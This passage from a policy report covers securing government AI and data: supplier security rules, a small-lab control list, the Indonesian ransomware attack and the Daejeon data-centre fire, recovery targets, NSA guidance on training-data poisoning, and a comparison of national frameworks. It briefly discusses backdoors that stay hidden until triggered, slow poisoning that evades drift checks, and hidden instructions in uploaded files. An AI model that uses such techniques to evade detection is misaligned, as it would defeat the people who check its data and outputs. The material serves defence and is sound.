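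The fullest account of the dispute is a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026). In the report, Anthropic acknowledged that the researchers had reached some business contacts and basic user account records, but said they had not reached customers' conversations, its AI systems' code or model weights. It accused Cathedral of exaggerating the national security implications, breaking some of the programme's rules and not disclosing everything it had done. Cathedral replied that it had kept its data access to a minimum, in line with good research practice.

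Both companies had reasons to present the event as they did. Cathedral sells AI security tools to governments and companies, so an alarming result helps it sell them, while Anthropic has customers to reassure. Alex Stamos, security chief at the AI company Cognition, read the report at the Post's invitation. He thought the researchers had found a significant problem, that all companies have difficulty with outside applications connected to their systems, and that Anthropic could have managed its suppliers better.

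The two sides agree on the route of the intrusion, which is the part that matters to a small supplier. A laboratory also connects calendars, chat, code storage and note-taking tools to one another, often by clicking "allow" once and forgetting about it. Anthropic noticed some of the intrusion and, according to 凤凰网, disabled the affected software until its vendors confirmed that they had fixed it. A five-person laboratory might not notice at all, and a Cyber Essentials certificate wouldn't necessarily help, because the laboratory can't install updates on somebody else's servers.

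### One rule for everyone, or rules that scale

Governments disagree about whether small suppliers should meet the same standard as large ones. Supporters of a single standard point to the risks in connected systems. In the electricity grid, poor security at one company can destabilise the supply for others, and widespread card fraud persuaded the payments industry to write common rules. Mitch and colleagues call this the problem of "weak links". Attackers look for suppliers that hold the data or have a way into the department, whatever their size, so an easier standard for small suppliers would show attackers which ones to target.

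A single rule also has practical advantages. A purchasing officer with no technical training can check whether a bidder has a certificate, but can't easily judge whether its security is "proportionate". Firms can't save money by describing themselves as low-risk, and those that spend on security know their competitors have to as well.

The case for scaling requirements is that strict rules burden small organisations more than large ones. A company of 5,000 people can hire someone to write documentation and handle audits, while in a laboratory of five the same work takes a researcher away for months. Strict rules can therefore push small firms out of the market and leave governments even more dependent on a few large suppliers. The alternative is to set one rule low enough for everybody, as Cyber Essentials does, but then a laboratory holding a million medical records has the same five controls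 as one holding public weather data. Mitch and colleagues outline an American scheme with low, medium and high tiers, based on the sensitivity of the data and the impact of a failure.

The better arguments on each side are largely compatible. The weak-links argument supports a minimum standard for every supplier, and the evidence on Cyber Essentials suggests that a short one is useful. Requirements beyond that minimum should vary with what the supplier holds and which systems it can reach, while its head count should affect how much help it gets. Under that rule, the letter-sorting laboratory would need more than the five Cyber Essentials controls because it holds claimants' letters, but much less than the company that runs the department's claims register.

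A department that wants its small suppliers to be secure may have to pay for that security in the contract or lend them a secure workspace, because a grant meant for researchers' salaries rarely leaves much money for log monitoring.

### A control list for the five-person laboratory

The invented laboratory has a professor, two postdoctoral researchers, a doctoral student and a part-time data manager. It holds 40,000 claimants' letters from the Department of Benefits, and has five laptops, its own server and an allocation on a national computing facility. The effort figures below are rough estimates of the initial work, in person-days, and assume the university's IT office responds to requests.

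| Order | Control | Effort (estimate) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Put one person in charge, and list the data, models, machines, accounts and outside services | 1 day |
| 2 | Turn on two-step sign-in for email, code storage and computing accounts, and end shared logins | 1 day |
| 3 | Close the accounts of former students and visitors, and remove administrator rights that people don't need | Half a day |
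| 4 | Set up automatic updates, firewalls and malware protection, and change default passwords | 2 days |
| 5 | Move the letters to an encrypted space that only the three people working on them can open | 2 days |
| 6 | Start a record of where each dataset came from and which model version used it | 1 day |
| 7 | Back up data, code and models where an intruder on the network can't delete them, then try restoring them | 2 days |
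| 8 | Disconnect outside applications that nobody needs, and limit what the others can read | 1 day |
| 9 | Switch on logs for the server and the letters, and send alerts about unusual access to a named person | 2 days |
| 10 | Write one page saying whom to call at the university, the department and the computing facility if something goes wrong | Half a day |
| 11 | Apply for Cyber Essentials, and for Plus if the contract requires it | 3 days, more for Plus |

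The whole list takes about 16 days, plus perhaps two hours a week to read alerts, close accounts and check updates. The first four items take four and a half days and cover most of what Cyber Essentials asks for, so a laboratory with only one free week should do those and not accept the letters until it has done the fifth. Back-ups and logs come next because of what Badva and colleagues found in real breaches. The sixth item is quick, but the laboratory has to do it before training begins.

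The certificate comes last because it is evidence of the earlier work. If the department requires it before signing, the laboratory can apply after the fourth item, as long as it still completes the rest. It should also ask the department whether the project needs all 40,000 letters. If 5,000 with the names removed would train the model nearly as well, sending only those would reduce the damage from a theft more cheaply than anything on the list.

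## Protecting national datasets and data centres, 2024 to 2026

The five-person laboratory could complete every item on its control list and still lose its letter-sorting tool to a fire in another organisation's building. The tool will need the claims register, as the benefits chatbot already does. If the department adds a third system to check claims for fraud, each project will have its own threat model and approval. Each team can accurately write that a day without its tool would be a nuisance, but nobody has to record what would happen if all three stopped at once.

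If three tools each have a 1% chance of a long outage in a given year, and the outages are independent, the chance of all three in the same year is one in a million. It rises to one in a hundred if the outages all come from one data centre. Fallbacks can share the weakness too. If the chatbot fails, users see a plain page with the helpline number, but the helpline's staff look up claims in the same register. The shared parts (registries, data centres, and cloud regions, which are groups of a cloud company's data centres in one area) therefore need a separate assessment that lists every service that would stop without each of them.

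### The ransomware attack in Surabaya, June 2024

At about 23:15 on 17 June 2024, intruders began trying to switch off the antivirus program at Indonesia's Temporary National Data Centre in Surabaya. At 00:54 on 20 June they started installing malicious files, deleting system files and disabling services, and a minute later the antivirus program crashed. ANTARA's *Menkominfo jelaskan kronologi serangan siber PDNS 2* (2024) takes these times from the communications minister's evidence to parliament. The intruders used ransomware, which locks files by encrypting them, and demanded US$8 million. An alert about the first attempts might have given staff two days to react.

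By 26 June the attack had disrupted 239 public institutions. Immigration and major airports were among the services affected. Another 43 institutions were not disrupted because they kept only backup copies in Surabaya. Later accounts, such as Lowy Institute's *Indonesia's cyber coordinator page not found*, give a figure of 282 disrupted agencies, which is the sum of these two numbers.

The government refused to pay, but it had few backups. The head of the national cyber agency told parliament that 98% of the data in one of the two compromised data centres had no backup, according to South China Morning Post's *Jokowi orders audit of Indonesia's data centres after cyberattack* (2024). The ministry had backup capacity, but agencies could choose whether to use it, and the minister said they had not done so because of tight budgets.

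Fulcrum's *Indonesia's National Data Centre Ransomware Attack* recounts that the attackers released the decryption key for free on 3 July. Officials quarantined the affected data and restored services in stages, and 86 were running again by mid-July. The deputy minister said in ANTARA's *Wamenkominfo layanan PDNS 2 sudah pulih total* (2024) that by 25 August all priority services worked and technicians had decrypted the data. That was 66 days after the encryption began. The free key is the most likely explanation for the decryption, in which case Indonesia recovered much of its data because the attackers chose to release the key.

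Indonesia's government made backups mandatory within days and announced a standby site in Batam, with data placed according to its sensitivity (Cabinet Secretariat of Indonesia, *Gov't Ensures Normal Operations at Temporary National Data Center*, 2024). It also adopted the "3-2-1" rule, which calls for three copies of the data on two kinds of storage, with one copy off-site. By September it had carried out 16 of 18 security recommendations. One of the two outstanding was hot backup, a standby copy that can take over at once.

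The centre was still underfunded, with 257 billion of the 542 billion rupiah it needed for 2024 and about 5.6% of what it needed for 2025. Agencies had skipped backups partly because of cost, so requiring backups without funding them may change less than it appears to.

### The fire in Daejeon, September 2025

The South Korean fire began during work to prevent fires by moving batteries out of the server rooms at the government's data centre in Daejeon. When the centre opened in 2005, its batteries had their own room in the basement. From 2012 staff placed batteries in the server rooms, and in 2014 the agency that runs the centre began buying lithium-ion ones. A fire at a private data centre in 2022 alerted staff to the danger, and in 2024 they started moving the batteries back to the basement. This history comes from *AI정부 인프라 거버넌스･혁신 추진방향* (2026), a reform plan by South Korea's national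 AI strategy committee (국가인공지능전략위원회).

At about 20:15 on 26 September 2025, a battery threw sparks during the move and set fire to a fifth-floor server room. Staff cut the room's power at 23:02 and shut down every system in the building between 02:50 and 06:20 the next morning. The fire was out by 18:00 that day.

State auditors later found that the contractor had passed the job through another company to two unlicensed firms, which worked without safety measures. The data centre had also refused a fire safety inspection (The Korea Times' *Subcontracting to unlicensed firms blamed for last year's data center fire* (2026)). A threat model limited to hostile outsiders would not have covered these failures.

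Officials first counted 647 halted systems, of which the fire had destroyed 96 and operators had shut down 551 as a precaution (BEST Magazine's *South Korea data centre fire halts 647 government services*). On 9 October, nearly two weeks after the fire, the government corrected the total to 709 (The Asia Business Daily's *Number of Systems Affected by NIRS Fire Revised to 709*). Officials should have been able to get that number from an up-to-date asset inventory on the first night.

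Of the 96 destroyed systems, 95 had backups (TechRadar's *South Korean government learns it needs a backup the hard way*), but none had disaster recovery (The Asia Business Daily's *NIRS Daejeon Headquarters*), which provides somewhere to run the service as well as a copy of the data. Without it, staff have to buy servers, install the software and copy the data across before anybody can log in.

Only G-Drive, where officials stored their work files, had no backup. It held 858 terabytes of data, which the government judged difficult to recover.

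Staff had 693 systems running again in Daejeon by 14 November. They moved the last 16 to a centre in Daegu and finished the restoration on 30 December, 95 days after the fire. The government approved about 178 billion won in emergency funds. During the outage, people had trouble with post office deliveries, mobile identity cards and cremation bookings, as The Asia Business Daily's *'NIRS Fire' Fully Restored After 95 Days... Government to Overhaul Infrastructure* reports.

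The need for disaster recovery was known before the fire. In March 2024 one agency requested it for a system in the highest class, and the data centre replied in April that the request had to wait until the government had settled its policy. A dedicated recovery centre at Gongju, first discussed in 2008, still hadn't opened when the fire broke out (The Asia Business Daily's *Disaster Recovery System Hindered by Budget Constraints... Gongju Center Opening Still Delayed*). The data centre ran the machines and the ministries ran the services, so nobody was responsible for the risk as a whole.

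The government now plans to close the Daejeon centre by 2030. In February 2026 it tightened the rules on public data centres, which must put fire-resistant walls between batteries and computers. Agencies with disaster recovery systems must also hold a realistic drill at least once a year. The drills follow the example of the state nuclear power company, which tests its own arrangements by cutting the power to its headquarters without warning.

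### Attacks on the buildings themselves

In March 2026 Iran attacked Amazon Web Services data centres in the United Arab Emirates. ARI reports that state media described strikes on "the enemy's technological infrastructure". A government that rents space in a foreign cloud region therefore takes on some of the host country's military risk. Questionnaires about passwords and encryption don't cover this risk.

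An attacker can also disrupt a data centre by damaging the infrastructure that serves it. According to ARI, the large transformers that supply data centres are often lightly guarded and can take months or years to replace, while most AI data centres have backup power for only a short time. Fibre cables often run along the same routes as power lines. Two data centres in different buildings, with different owners, can still depend on the same substation. Anyone choosing a standby site therefore has to trace its power supply and cable routes as well as measure its distance from the main site.

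### Recovery time and recovery point

Planners set two targets for each system. The recovery time objective (RTO) is how long the service may be down. The recovery point objective (RPO) is how much recent data the organisation can accept losing, measured as time before the failure.

Suppose the claims register receives 600 changes an hour, day and night, and the department backs it up at midnight. A fire destroys the register at 16:00. The backup is 16 hours old, so 9,600 changes are lost, including new bank accounts and reported deaths. Finding and preparing servers takes four hours. Copying the register's 36 terabytes from the backup at one gigabyte a second takes another ten, so the service returns at 06:00 the next morning.

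The department would have missed both an RTO of 12 hours and an RPO of five minutes. Backing up changes every five minutes would have met the RPO and limited the loss to about 50 changes, but the service would still have taken 14 hours to return. At the same copying speed, restoring G-Drive would have taken about ten days even if a backup had existed.

국가인공지능전략위원회 proposed targets for four classes of government system:

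| Class | Example | RTO | RPO | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1, national core | Resident register | Up to 1 hour | No loss | Two centres run the service at the same time |
| A2, essential to the public | Disease control information | 3 to 12 hours | A few minutes | A standby system waits in another centre |
| A3, important to administration | Budget accounts | 1 to 5 days | A few minutes | Data copied continuously, for use on other servers |
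| A4, general | Agency home pages | Not set | Not set | Backup copies kept at a remote site |

Cost explains why not every system is in the top class. The 2026 plan gives 212 billion won to 13 systems that will run in two centres at once, and 94 billion to 121 systems that will only have their data copied. That averages about 16 billion won per system in the first group and less than 1 billion in the second, although the systems differ in size. One expert on the committee's task force thought the interior ministry's limits of 12 hours and five days were too generous for cloud systems but hard to meet for old ones, because the agency would have to buy new servers through government procurement.

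Running two live copies protects against a fire, but much less against an intruder. If ransomware encrypts the register in one centre, continuous copying can spread the encrypted data to the other within seconds. The Korean plan therefore requires separate backups even for systems with full disaster recovery.

Slow corruption of data is worse. If someone has been planting false records for 45 days and the department keeps backups for 30, every backup contains false records. How long it keeps backups should depend on how long tampering might go unnoticed, which for training data could be many months.

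### The 2025 guidance on AI data

A recovery plan restores an agency's data whether or not the data was correct. Guidance on AI data security from NSA (2025) and five partner agencies in the United States, Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom deals with correctness and covers three areas of risk.

The data supply chain is the route by which data reaches a model, often through third parties. The agencies discuss the poisoning routes that Carlini and colleagues had demonstrated, and advise buyers to ask model and dataset suppliers for a formal certificate that their data contains nothing *known* to be compromised. For a department that rents its model, the certificate may be the only evidence available, but it is weak evidence because a supplier can sign it truthfully without checking carefully.

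The second area is maliciously modified data. NSA's recommended measures include searching for anomalies before each round of training, combining several models so that poisoning one has less effect, and adding clean data to outnumber the poisoned examples. Adding clean data looks doubtful as a defence, because Souly and colleagues found that larger training sets were hardly any harder to poison. NSA also covers accidental faults here, such as duplicates and missing descriptions of what the data means.

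The remaining area is drift, in which the data a system processes gradually stops resembling the data it was trained on. A model that sorts claimants' letters will get worse when a new benefit prompts letters on a subject absent from its training data. The remedy is to keep monitoring the system's inputs and outputs, and to retrain it.

The agencies suggest using speed to tell drift from an attack, since a slow decline is probably drift and a sudden change is more likely to be an attack. This is a reasonable first guess but a poor rule. One of their own examples of drift, a data source switching from miles to kilometres, would cause a sudden change. An attacker can also work slowly, and a backdoor causes no visible change until someone triggers it.

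The guidance lists ten practices, most of them familiar from ordinary security: encryption, access controls, secure storage and deletion, trusted computing environments, techniques such as masking names, and regular risk assessments. Under one of these, an AI system's output should generally have the same classification as its input, so the department has to protect any benefits chatbot logs that contain claim details as carefully as the register. The other three are hashes, digital signatures and provenance records.

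### How to tell whether somebody has changed the data

The department could protect the 12,000 pages in the chatbot's index like this:

1. **Hash each page.** The hash is the page's fingerprint, a short string of characters that changes completely if anyone alters a single comma.
2. **Sign the list of hashes.** The official responsible uses a private key, which nobody else has, to produce a signature for the list. Anyone with the matching public key can check that this key signed exactly this list.
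3. **Record where each page came from.** The record gives the address, the time, the account that last edited the page, and every later change. New entries go at the end, and nobody can alter old ones without leaving a trace.
4. **Check before use.** The application recalculates the hashes, compares them with the signed list and refuses to load the index if anything differs. NSA gives the same advice for training: if the check fails, stop and audit the database.

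Suppose a criminal steals a council password and puts a false bank account number on a page at 21:00. The nightly job collects the page at 02:00 and hashes it, and the list is signed with the official's key. Every check passes. A hash shows that a file hasn't changed since it was hashed, but not that it was right at the time. It also can't distinguish a harmless change from a dangerous one, and it is no help if the attacker can replace both the file and the stored hash.

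A signature closes that last gap, because the attacker can't sign a new list without the private key. But it only identifies the key, so someone who has stolen it, or an official who signs without checking the list, can still produce a valid signature. The signature on last year's list also stays valid, so the application has to check the date.

The provenance record wouldn't have stopped the false number either, because it would correctly show an edit from a genuine council account. The record is mainly useful once someone reports the fraud, when staff can find every page that account has edited and replace them with the versions from before the theft. They can't trace changes that nobody recorded, and if a source gives false information about itself, the resulting entry looks the same as an accurate one.

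### Secrets that have to last for decades

Signatures and encryption depend on mathematical problems that are too hard for today's computers. A large quantum computer could solve the problems behind the most widely used methods for signing data and exchanging keys. An attacker can record encrypted traffic now and decrypt it once such a computer exists.

This matters most for information that must stay secret for a long time. Suppose the address of a claimant in hiding must stay secret for 30 years, and the department finishes replacing its encryption in 2032. Messages containing the address that somebody records in 2031 must stay unreadable until 2061. The department has a problem if a quantum computer that can break the old encryption might exist before then, even if it doesn't believe one is close.

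In May 2025, the NSA recommended quantum-resistant signatures for training data. It describes AES-256, a common method of encrypting stored data, as already quantum-resistant. AES-256 is not enough to protect data in transit, because two computers must first agree on a key, and the older methods of doing so are vulnerable to quantum attack.

A department can sensibly start with the data that must stay secret longest, and list every place where it uses encryption or digital signatures. It should also build systems so that staff can replace an algorithm without rebuilding the rest of the system. For signing datasets, the NSA cites two new standards, one based on lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) and the other on hash functions. If researchers found a weakness in one, a department could switch to the other.

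### The argument over critical infrastructure status

Some researchers think facilities this important need a special legal status. ARI wants the US president to designate AI as a critical infrastructure sector, which would bring a lead federal agency, incident reporting duties, a list of the most important companies, and threat intelligence. ARI applies four tests from CISA, the US cyber agency: the sector performs a common function, its loss would be debilitating, existing rules don't manage the risk, and coordination would help. TRENDS Research's *Digital Deterrence Architecture for the Protection of AI Data Centers* (2026) makes a similar case for data centres, on the grounds that many industries depend on a few sites and that a power or cooling fault can shut a site down.

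Critics of designating AI as a critical infrastructure sector could draw on two earlier refusals, which ARI describes. In 2024 the White House declined to designate space systems and the bioeconomy. Officials said that space was already part of many other sectors, and that the bioeconomy's risks were not unique enough. Much the same could be said of AI. ARI answers, fairly, that poisoned training data and stolen model weights have no parallel elsewhere, but the transformers and cables it worries about already belong to the energy and communications sectors. Its proposed sector is also so broad, running from chip design to the delivery of finished services, that designation alone would give little guidance on what to protect first.

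Critical status also does not guarantee that a system can recover. South Korea's budget and accounting system, dBrain, already counted as critical under the country's infrastructure protection law, but in 2026 it was still due to get a live duplicate.

Reporting duties and a lead agency would probably help, especially where nobody is clearly in charge. But the Korean classes are more useful to a department than a label for the whole industry, because they are based on what the public would lose. The benefits chatbot might be A4, since people can phone instead, and the claims register would be at least A2. If the helpline can't work without the register, the department has a good argument for classing the register as A1.

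## National frameworks for government AI compared, 2025 to 2026

The United Arab Emirates, Malaysia, Saudi Arabia, Singapore, Ireland and Pakistan have all published frameworks or drafts setting out what they expect of government AI systems. Like the European Standard EN 304 223, most call for organisations to know their assets, check their suppliers, test, monitor and prepare for incidents. The frameworks differ more in who has to comply and in how clearly they identify the person who decides that a system may go live.

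### Six frameworks side by side

The UAE Cyber Security Council's *National Artificial Intelligence Security Policy* sets minimum requirements in six areas, from governance to monitoring and response. Malaysia's equivalent, the *AI Systems Cyber Security Framework* (AISCF) from the National Cyber Security Agency (NACSA), covers AI systems from development to retirement. The older *Launch of Guidelines and Companion Guide on Securing Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2024), from the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore, describes five stages that closely match those in the British Code and lists the joint guidelines of 2023 among its sources.

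Saudi Arabia has only draft guidelines, which its National Cybersecurity Authority opened for comment from 5 July to 5 August 2026 (*NCA Launches Public Consultation on "AI Cybersecurity Guidelines"*, 2026). Ireland's NCSC-IE advises public bodies in *Securing AI Adoption in the Public Sector*, a companion to its risk assessment. Pakistan's Ministry of IT & Telecom makes secure AI one of the six pillars of its *National Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2025), which is mostly about funding, training, computing power and industry adoption of AI.

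The Irish and Pakistani entries below are based on the guidelines and the policy themselves. The other four are based on official summaries, announcements and statements, so "not stated" in those entries means only that the point doesn't appear in those sources, though it may well appear in the full documents.

| Country | Who is covered | Does it bind? | Threat modelling | Who approves release | What suppliers must show | How incidents are reported |
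|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UAE | Organisations and individuals using AI | Minimum requirements; penalties not stated | Users must anticipate attacks on AI; method not stated | Not stated | Users must manage supply-chain risk; evidence not stated | Users need a reporting process; a separate national framework sets reporting requirements |
| Malaysia | Public and private sectors | Reference only, for now | Risk-based approach; threat modelling not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated; a 2024 law covers critical infrastructure |
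| Saudi Arabia (draft) | All entities that use AI or plan to | No | Not stated | Not stated | Supplier security is one of four domains; evidence not stated | Not stated; a separate draft covers government bodies |
| Singapore | Organisations adopting AI | No, but "strongly encouraged" | Risk assessment; threat modelling not stated | Not stated | Supply-chain security; evidence not stated | Owners set up an incident process; reports to government not stated |
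| Ireland | Public bodies | No | Yes, for the model, data pipeline and interfaces | Formal sign-off; each body decides whose | Software component list, patching record, independent assurance reports | Each body lists the legal notifications it may owe |
| Pakistan | Public and private sectors | A policy, not a statute; it calls for penalties | Not stated; impact assessments for high-impact systems | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |

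Only the UAE clearly presents its framework as a set of requirements. Malaysia's agency chief said before the release that its guidelines would be a reference and not mandatory for the time being, according to the law firm Skrine's *AI Security Guidelines Expected in July 2026*. Digital Policy Alert's *National Cybersecurity Authority closes consultation on the draft AI Cybersecurity Guidelines* (2026) describes the Saudi draft as non-binding recommendations. However, the cover of the Arabic version carries a different English title, the National Cybersecurity Authority's *AI Cybersecurity Controls* (2026). This may be left over from an earlier draft, but "controls" suggests something firmer than "guidelines", so an agency would want to know which word the final version will use.

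The firmest duties tend to come from older kinds of law, which apply to critical services whether or not they use AI. Malaysia's 2024 cyber security law requires bodies that the government has designated as critical to carry out risk assessments and audits, and to report any incident to NACSA and their sector's lead agency (PwC's *Cyber Security Act 2024*). Singapore tightened its rules for critical services in July 2026 because of AI threats, and now requires company boards to be involved and services to use special detection tools (Berita Harian's *Singapura perketat kawal selia AI ancaman siber* (2026)). The UAE Cyber Security Council's *Cyber Incident Response Framework* sets that country's reporting requirements.

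Under laws like Malaysia's, the Department of Benefits would probably have to report an intruder in its claims register if the government had designated the register as critical. It might not have to report that for a week its chatbot had given claimants the wrong deadline.

Two governments plan to close that gap. A separate Saudi draft on responsible AI would require government bodies to report serious incidents immediately and shut systems down as far as necessary to limit the harm, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Saudi Data and Artificial Intelligence Authority opened consultation* (2026). The draft comes from the data and AI authority, not the cybersecurity regulator, so a Saudi ministry could be working with two agencies on the same incident.

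Malaysia's proposed AI Governance Bill would go further and require reports of all AI incidents, according to the law firm Rahmat Lim & Partners (2026). The digital minister told parliament on 24 November that the reports would help the government find patterns of risk and improve safeguards (Xinhua, *Malaysia considering measures, response mechanism for high-risk AI, says official*, 2026). The risks he mentioned included children becoming emotionally dependent on chatbots, so the scheme would cover much more than security. Collecting reports of every incident should reveal patterns that a scheme limited to disasters would miss, but only if officials read them. American agencies didn't always read the reports from their cloud suppliers.

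The bill also sorts systems into three tiers. The top tier is for systems intended to cause harm, the middle tier, which the bill calls high risk, is for systems that create a risk of harm without that intent, and the lowest is for systems with no foreseeable material harm. The benefits chatbot could show one claimant another's record, so it would probably fall into the middle tier. Many ordinary government systems would too, unless the authority sets a high threshold for material harm.

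Malaysia's guidance on agents is unusually specific. The Star's *Risk-based approach vital in ensuring digital safety* quotes NACSA's chief executive as saying that under the AISCF each agent should have its own traceable identity, a responsible owner, minimal permissions that expire, continuous monitoring and a kill switch. He also wants explicit human approval for high-impact actions, including changing who receives a payment.

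That would apply to the department's plan to let claimants change their bank accounts through the chat window. The article doesn't specify whose approval counts. If the claimant's own click is enough, a thief signed in as the claimant could approve the change. If an official has to approve each change, checking 200 changes a day at three minutes each would take ten hours of staff time. The second reading is safer, but the department would have to pay for that time.

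### What Irish public bodies have to lose, and what they reported

Ireland's risk assessment sorts the assets at risk into six groups:

- **Data**, including citizens' personal details, commercially or legally sensitive files and classified material from partners such as the EU and NATO.
- **Identity and access management**, the systems that decide who and what may open each resource.
- **Networks, servers and the AI models themselves.**
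- **AI agents**, which often hold powerful credentials and connect to databases.
- **Working processes**, which can fail if staff act on wrong outputs.
- **Suppliers.** If one company provides live data to several services, a breach there could disrupt all of them together.

The list is broader than a typical equipment inventory. The Department of Benefits could have a complete record of its servers and still have no record that helpline staff now rely on the chatbot's answers.

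To find out how public bodies were using AI, NCSC-IE sent a survey link to 77 people who represent them. Twelve replied, a response rate of 16%, from eight government departments and four agencies. NCSC-IE gives most results as percentages, but with so few replies the counts are easier to interpret:

| Finding | Respondents out of 12 |
|---|---|
| Have policies and some basic security controls for AI | 9 |
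| Plan to pilot new AI tools within a year | 7 |
| Plan to expand their use of existing tools | 6 |
| Plan to add new security controls within a year | 3 |
| Have trouble with data quality | 7 |
| Worry about data protection | 7 |
| Lack access to staff with the right skills | 6 |
| Cite budget or resource limits | 1 |
| Are concerned about staff using unapproved AI tools | 11 |

More than twice as many respondents planned to try new AI as planned to add security controls. Some may already have the controls they need, but NCSC-IE also found that few organisations monitor their AI systems for AI-specific problems. Seven of the twelve respondents were very concerned about unapproved tools, often called "shadow AI", while at most one was very concerned about prompt injection. They may be right about their current risks, since an official who pastes a case file into a free chatbot can cause a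 leak without any attacker. Their priorities will probably have to change once they connect models to both outside documents and official records.

Twelve survey replies are too few to support precise claims about the Irish public sector. Even in a random sample from a large group, nine out of twelve would be consistent with a true share anywhere from about 43% to 95%. This sample wasn't random, and people who answer a voluntary survey about AI security may well work in bodies that take it more seriously. NCSC-IE also held interviews, which support its general picture that adoption is early but speeding up. The survey is still useful as a list of problems that departments have.

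### Seven principles over five stages

NCSC-IE wrote its guidelines in response to these findings and aimed them partly at small bodies without AI security specialists. The seven principles follow the life cycle of an AI system, and each comes with questions for organisations to answer.

| Stage | Principle | One of its questions, paraphrased |
|---|---|---|
| Design | 1. Design with an understanding of the risks | Did the body set security requirements before it chose a supplier? |
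| Development | 2. Identify, secure and trace all assets | Can staff trace each asset's owners and every change to it? |
| Development | 3. Build in controls and check the supply chain | Can the body quickly replace an open-source model that its developers withdraw? |
| Deployment | 4. Test rigorously | Did the body set its readiness criteria before testing? |
| Deployment | 5. Keep the system accountable and explainable | Does a trained person have the authority and access to override it? |
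| Maintenance | 6. Watch the system and respond quickly | Are the logs good enough to reconstruct an incident? |
| End of life | 7. Retire the system safely | Has somebody revoked every key and service account? |

The fourth principle partly fills a gap in the British Code, which requires testing but sets no pass mark. An Irish body should choose its own pass mark before testing and get formal sign-off against it. The body could still choose a lax mark, but it couldn't see three exposed claims in 1,000 trials and then decide that three was acceptable.

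The seventh is easy to neglect because people have little interest in a system that is about to close, but such a system can do as much damage as a new one. In NCSC-IE's invented example, a water company is replacing its old AI tools. Spies get into a supplier's system that the company has scheduled for retirement and make it give false readings, so contaminated water goes unnoticed.

Two worked scenarios show how the effort should vary. In the simpler one, a department of about 500 people gives staff a writing assistant that can access only what they type or upload. The department writes an acceptable use policy, requires two-step sign-in and training, and runs a four-week pilot. Each month it reviews the logs and checks that no update has re-enabled the supplier's training on the department's data, which takes little effort and would otherwise be hard to notice.

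Another of the scenario's controls looks weaker because it relies on staff to spot instructions hidden in files. Staff may upload only documents whose full contents they have inspected, but most people can't see hidden text by reading a document. The department would be safer if software removed hidden text before the upload.

The other scenario closely resembles the benefits chatbot. A large department builds a public assistant for questions about entitlements and an internal version for caseworkers. The department runs an open-source model on a private cloud to keep control of citizens' questions. The public version sits in a separate security zone, so an intruder there can't reach the knowledge base or the internal version. Both versions exclude live case files and personal data.

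The Department of Benefits, by contrast, connected its chatbot to the claims register. The Irish design avoids the worst threats in the department's threat model by leaving out the connection that creates them. Claimants would have to check their payments elsewhere, which is a real loss, but a department with few security staff might reasonably accept it.

A steering group approves the Irish project. The chief information officer chairs it, and the members include the head of IT security, the data protection officer and the heads of the units involved. Such a group has more expertise than one official, but it may be harder to establish afterwards who accepted a particular risk than under the American procedure, where one authorising official signs. The guidelines reduce this problem by stating that each use of AI should have a named accountable owner.

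The guidelines consist of questions, so a body can answer "no" to several and still truthfully say that it used them. NCSC-IE refers organisations that want an auditable, provision-by-provision standard to the ETSI documents. It also recommends CyFun, a general security framework, and expects CyFun certification to become available in Ireland in 2027. NCSC-IE states that nothing in the guidelines counts as approval or acceptance of risk, so each body remains responsible.

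### What Oxford's readiness metric can measure

While the Irish guidelines help one organisation examine one system, GCSCC's National AI Cybersecurity Readiness Metric, published in March 2026, is for examining a whole country. Researchers at Oxford developed the metric over two years, consulted more than 200 experts and tried it in three countries.

The metric has 59 indicators in ten areas: strategy, incident response, law enforcement, regulation, standards and the security market, organisations' practices, public awareness, trust in digital services, education, and defence. Each indicator is a statement that may or may not be true of a country, for example that national crisis planning accounts for AI risks and includes coordination between the main actors, or that regulators have the skills and resources to oversee AI security standards.

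A government can use the indicators to find gaps that no single department would notice. For example, every ministry might have a sound incident plan while the national response team has nobody who can investigate a manipulated model. The indicators also cover factors outside any department's control, such as whether universities train enough specialists and whether organisations can buy insurance against a compromised AI system. A country that repeats the exercise every two years or so can check whether the gaps are closing.

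The published metric would be a poor basis for ranking countries because it has no weights or pass marks, so a country that meets 40 indicators isn't necessarily better protected than one that meets 30. Some indicators require results, such as enough trained workers to meet demand. Others require only that somebody has considered a question, such as how AI might improve awareness campaigns, and a government could meet those by holding a discussion. Another indicator is that internet users trust government services that use AI, but people can trust an insecure service until it fails.

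The metric also cannot show that a particular system is secure. A country could do well in all ten areas and still run a benefits chatbot that shows users other people's claims.

### Can agencies staff what governments promise?

The most common criticism of national AI policies is that governments promise more than their agencies have the staff to deliver. GCSCC uses one group of indicators relevant to this criticism to assess whether a country has allocated the resources its strategy needs and given named bodies clear roles. Critics of Pakistan's policy argue that it does neither well enough.

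Under the security pillar of Pakistan's AI policy, the government would publish a register of public-sector AI systems, assess high-impact systems throughout their lives, audit compliance regularly and create penalties. A new AI Directorate would issue rules, and an AI Council chaired by the IT minister would oversee the whole policy. The government set a 2026 deadline for creating the Directorate and noted that the country had no provision for regulating AI at the time.

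*National Artificial Intelligence Policy 2025* (2025), an analysis by the Pakistani campaign group Digital Rights Foundation, calls the policy's short- and medium-term targets overly ambitious and in some cases impractical. Eight months into 2025, there was little sign of progress. The group also points out that the Council has no stated basis in law, so other bodies could ignore or challenge its decisions, and that security "guidelines" may not be binding. The Directorate was supposed to sit under a data protection commission, but Pakistan's data protection bill had not passed.

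The policy's figures support the criticism. It aims to train every public servant in the basics of AI and data protection by 2027, while its action plan aims to train at least 70% of existing staff in AI by 2026. The number of companies due to use a supervised testing scheme by 2027 is 20 in one place and 50 in another. The government reserves at least 30% of an existing research fund for AI research and commercial development, but sets no comparable amount for audits or for the Directorate. It also plans to measure success partly by a fall in data breaches, without giving a starting figure. Better monitoring usually uncovers more breaches at first, so an effective agency could appear to be failing.

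Digital Rights Foundation also objects that, without a data protection law or independent oversight, the policy's AI systems for detecting threats in real time could become tools of mass surveillance. More staff wouldn't solve this problem. Security teams do need to monitor networks, but before buying the equipment, a government should limit what they collect and how long they keep it.

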